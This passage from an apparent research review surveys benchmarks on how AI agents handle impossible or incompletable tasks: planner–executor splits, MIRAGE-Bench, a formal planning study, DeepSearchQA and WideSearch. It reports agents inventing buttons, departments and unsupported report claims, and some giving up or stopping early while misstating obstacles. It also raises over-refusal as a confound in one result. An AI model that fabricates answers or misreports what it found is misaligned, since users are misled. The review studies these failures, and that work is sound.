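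Dividing the work between two models had a larger effect. The planner broke the task into steps, and the executor carried them out. The table shows how often each planner wrongly continued, both when working alone and when paired with another model.

| Planner | Alone | With a separate executor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
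| Qwen3.5 122B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% |

The paper's introduction reports that the average rate fell from 54.6% to 17.5%. Those figures compare DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone with DeepSeek-V4-Pro carrying out GPT-5.5's plans, so part of the improvement comes from using a planner that was already better at stopping. The comparison in the table is fairer because the planner stays the same. Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning exposes a missing tool early because the planner must first name the abilities a task needs.

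But the pairs attempted only impossible tasks, where a planner that rejected everything would score perfectly. Qwen's 2.6% could therefore reflect good judgement or a tendency to refuse. To tell which, the same pairs would have to attempt the original, solvable tasks, just as abstention training needs a test of how many correct answers it suppresses.

### Invented buttons and impossible plans

Agents can also respond to a missing element by inventing it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pausing agents' runs just before a likely mistake and asking various models for the next action. Another model judged whether the action fitted the information available. When a web page lacked a button that the task seemed to require, models often tried to click it anyway. In a simulated office chat, a colleague asked which department had organised a meeting. DeepSeek's chat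 model answered Engineering, though nothing in its instructions or the conversation supported this. GPT-4o also made up an answer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user for the information.

On tasks with unachievable goals, the models invented something in 35% to 65% of cases. The judge could also mark an action as incomplete, for instance when the agent kept looking for a missing field without inventing it or reporting the problem. If incomplete actions earned half credit, which fits the published scores, GPT-4o invented something in 59% of cases, kept looking in about 33% and reported the problem in about 8%.

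These rates don't estimate how often agents invent things in everyday use, because the researchers chose moments where a mistake was likely. The judge also agreed with human ratings only about 76% of the time, and all the models date from 2024 or 2025.

Agents that write research reports from material they collect on the web have a similar problem. Yu and colleagues used a model to check such reports against the collected sources, and found unsupported claims in 80 of 100 reports by one agent and 25 of 100 by another. They say this often happens when the requested structure calls for information the agent hasn't found. An outline with a heading for every subtopic can therefore act like a quota prompt.

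An agent given an impossible goal can make up an entire plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 50 planning problems written in plain language, such as moving parcels between cities. Ten had no solution, including one that required a tower of blocks that formed a loop, with each block resting on another. Software checked every step against a formal version of each problem that the models couldn't see.

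The models identified impossible problems in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. They wrongly called a solvable problem impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, so their threshold for giving up was very high. The 8.9% figure may overstate their ability. When the models had to write a complete plan at once, 13 of their 22 correct refusals came from a single problem, in which a robot's grippers could never pick anything up.

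The study also compared writing a whole plan at once with acting step by step, where the models could inspect the current state. They recognised 9.2% of the impossible problems when planning and 8.3% when acting. The opportunity to get feedback made no visible difference, but this was a weak test of feedback because any illegal move ended the attempt before the agents could learn from it, and they checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions. The study deliberately left out models trained to reason at length. It cites earlier work in which one such model, o1-preview, recognised 27% of unsolvable block-stacking problems.

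### Searches for a complete list

Feedback helps a search agent that has to return a list less than it helps a coding agent. A refused edit clearly shows an obstacle, but a search that finds nothing new could mean that the list is complete or that the query was poor. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between evidence of absence and absence of evidence. Its benchmark has 900 questions, most of which require several steps of searching. One asks for every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%.

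The table shows how four of the agents did in January 2026. The missing-items column covers the answers left after subtracting the other outcomes, and some of them also contained false items.

| Agent | Exactly right | All true items, plus false ones | Some true items missing | No true items | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 14.1% | 79.0% |
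| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.6% | 9.9% | 20.8% | 12.8% | 76.9% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 23.9% | 20.1% | 66.5% |

All four agents made both kinds of error, and missing items were more common than complete lists with false additions. Gupta and colleagues attribute the missing items to stopping too early and the false additions to including doubtful answers to raise recall. But the benchmark scores only the final answer, which doesn't show why an item is missing. In one case, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly held all the data, reported that it couldn't open the file, and gave up. Gemini Deep Research met the same obstacle, looked elsewhere and found part of the answer. The paper's main example of a stopping failure is also doubtful, because GPT-5 Pro listed the right group of botanists but didn't remove the ones the question excluded.

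Scores have risen since then. OpenRouter (2026) reports that in August the best configuration it tested, Claude Opus 5 with a budget of 25 search turns, reached 77.0% under a strict standard that allows no missing items or unsupported extras. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi lists Anthropic's published score of 94.2% for Claude Mythos 5. The two figures may not use the same measure, and scores can differ widely between measures. For Gemini Deep Research, F1 was 16 points higher than the share of exactly right answers.

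*WideSearch* (2025) asks for whole tables and instructs its agents to gather comprehensive and reliable information. *Web2BigTable* (2026) explains that WideSearch's strictest measure counts a table as a success only if every row and cell matches. Comparisons from July 2026 in *SearchOS-V1* (2026) use less strict measures. A single agent working in a simple loop had a row precision of 58.0% and a row recall of 48.8%. A system that divides the search among several agents had nearly the same precision, 59.0%, but a recall of 55.8%. It found more of the true rows without a larger share of wrong ones, so the single agent probably stopped when it could still have found more. The wrong rows weren't necessarily invented, since one wrong cell can make a whole row wrong, and about 83% of the single agent's cells were correct.

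Search records give more direct evidence of when agents stop. Yu and colleagues ran two models with the same software and the same two tools on about 100 tasks from each of four benchmarks. Most of these tasks have a single answer. They used GPT-5 to mark where in the records an agent had answered before collecting the necessary evidence.

| Benchmark | MiroThinker 30B, stopped too soon | GPT-5-mini, stopped too soon | MiroThinker 30B, accuracy | GPT-5-mini, accuracy |
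|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 4 | 20 | 17% | 15% |
| BrowseComp-zh | 1 | 38 | 42% | 29% |
| GAIA | 12 | 41 | 63% | 56% |
| XBench-DS | 1 | 75 | 73% | 41% |

In total, GPT-5-mini stopped before the evidence was complete 174 times and MiroThinker 18 times. Since the tools and software were the same, the difference must come from the models. MiroThinker more often made the opposite mistake, following unproductive leads in 26 cases compared with five for GPT-5-mini. On XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini stopped too soon on 75 of the 100 tasks but answered 41 of the 100 correctly, so at least 16 of its early stops still gave the right answer. It may have already known those answers or guessed them.

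### How far the likeness goes

Invented buttons, made-up replies and unsupported report sections closely resemble invented list items. The task calls for a certain kind of thing, such as a button, a department or a sixth ring colour, and the model supplies a plausible example. An agent's invented button is more surprising in one respect, because the page the agent is reading shows that the button is missing.

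Over-persistence has less in common with confabulation. The extra calls in ImpasseBench were valid commands that produced real results, and an agent can repeat a refused edit 30 times without stating anything false. Its mistake is to continue despite evidence that it should stop. This is closer to the cases described earlier, where a model's internal signals reflect its likely errors but fail to govern its output, except that here researchers can read the evidence in plain text without a probe.

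It is less certain whether the models had understood that evidence. The evidence point is based on what a careful reader could conclude from the text, and the model may not have reached the same conclusion. When agents asked for help, they nearly always described the obstacle correctly, but the request form prompted them to do so, and filling it in may have led them to identify the obstacle. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-Coder 30B often failed to connect its observations. If so, it failed partly because of poor reasoning, while other models may have recognised the obstacle and continued anyway. Researchers could test this by copying a run at the evidence point and asking the copy whether it can still finish the task alone.

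Exhaustive search is the agent task most like listing from memory, because no search result shows that the list is complete. The lack of such a signal also limits what added software can do. A simple program can detect a refused edit and remind a coding agent to ask for help, as the monitor did for Qwen. But when a search agent has found 14 countries and there may be a fifteenth, the program has nothing equally clear to detect.
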